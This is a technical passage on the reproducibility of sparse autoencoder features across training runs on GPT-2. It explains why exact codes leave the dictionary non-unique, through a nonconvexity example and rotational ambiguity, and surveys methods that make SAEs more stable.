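Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across training runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on GPT-2, and for each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs had an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an atom had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Most atoms reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75 percent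 figure isn't directly comparable with the 42 percent for Pythia, because it doesn't take the encoder into account and comes from a smaller dictionary on a different model.

Gerasimov and colleagues also combined repetition with an intervention. They switched off some atoms, put the resulting reconstruction into the model and measured the next-token loss. Switching off atoms that return in at least 95 percent of runs raised the loss much more than switching off unstable atoms, which return in at most 5 percent. Because unstable atoms activate less often, they switched off four times as many of them, and the loss still rose only modestly. In these SAEs, then, the features that return are also mostly the ones that affect the model's predictions. Unstable atoms more often activated on surface details such as punctuation or parts of words.

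But the two tests do not always agree. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens shared only 2 percent of their atoms but scored similarly on targeted probe perturbation. RAVEL scores varied more but did not consistently improve with more data. Two dictionaries can therefore divide the activations into different features and still allow similarly selective interventions.

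### Why exact codes do not make the dictionary unique

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the nonconvex SAE loss, which has many local optima. Computing exact codes makes the inner problem easy but leaves the outer problem nonconvex.

An example with two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 0.1 shows that the outer problem is not convex. The dictionary with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an average lasso objective of 0.095, and so does the same dictionary with its atoms in the opposite order. If the outer problem were convex, the dictionary halfway between them would have an objective of at most 0.095. But that dictionary has two copies of the atom (0.5, 0.5), and its objective is 0.34, even with exact codes.

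Exact codes remove the influence of the encoder's initial weights, and with it the failure described earlier in which a unit never activates. The result can still depend on the dictionary's starting point, because the outer problem can have local optima with different atoms as well as ones that only reorder the same atoms, which is harmless in itself.

Even a perfect outer optimizer might find different dictionaries in different runs. Suppose a feature occupies three dimensions and its values are spread evenly over a sphere. If the other atoms are perpendicular to this space, rotating the feature's atoms within it leaves the average objective unchanged. An atom from one run can therefore have a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the closest atom from another, which is too low to count as a match.

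Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. Their unstable atoms differed from run to run but spanned a similar space, which had fewer effective dimensions than the space of the stable atoms. In synthetic data with low-dimensional features, SAEs also recovered the right space but not the individual directions. A more accurate solver would not remove this ambiguity. It may be better to treat such a group of atoms as one multidimensional feature.

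More data also doesn't guarantee that repeated runs learn the same dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on the full data and on a random fraction of it approach the same dictionary as the data grows, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique up to the order of the atoms. Computing exact codes doesn't guarantee either condition.

It is still unclear whether exact codes improve agreement between training runs in practice. ReLU SAEs are more stable, which suggests that an ℓ1 penalty may help, but they use one-pass encoders rather than exact codes. Stanford AI Lab reports benchmark scores for DB-KSVD but no comparison between seeds, and there seems to be no published test of classical dictionary learning comparable to Paulo and Belrose's. Such a test should compare only the dictionaries, because a method without an encoder has no encoder directions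 to match.

Other methods improve agreement without a per-input solver. Nelson and colleagues made small changes to the architecture and training of TopK SAEs that improved both stability and reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. This method requires training several SAEs first.
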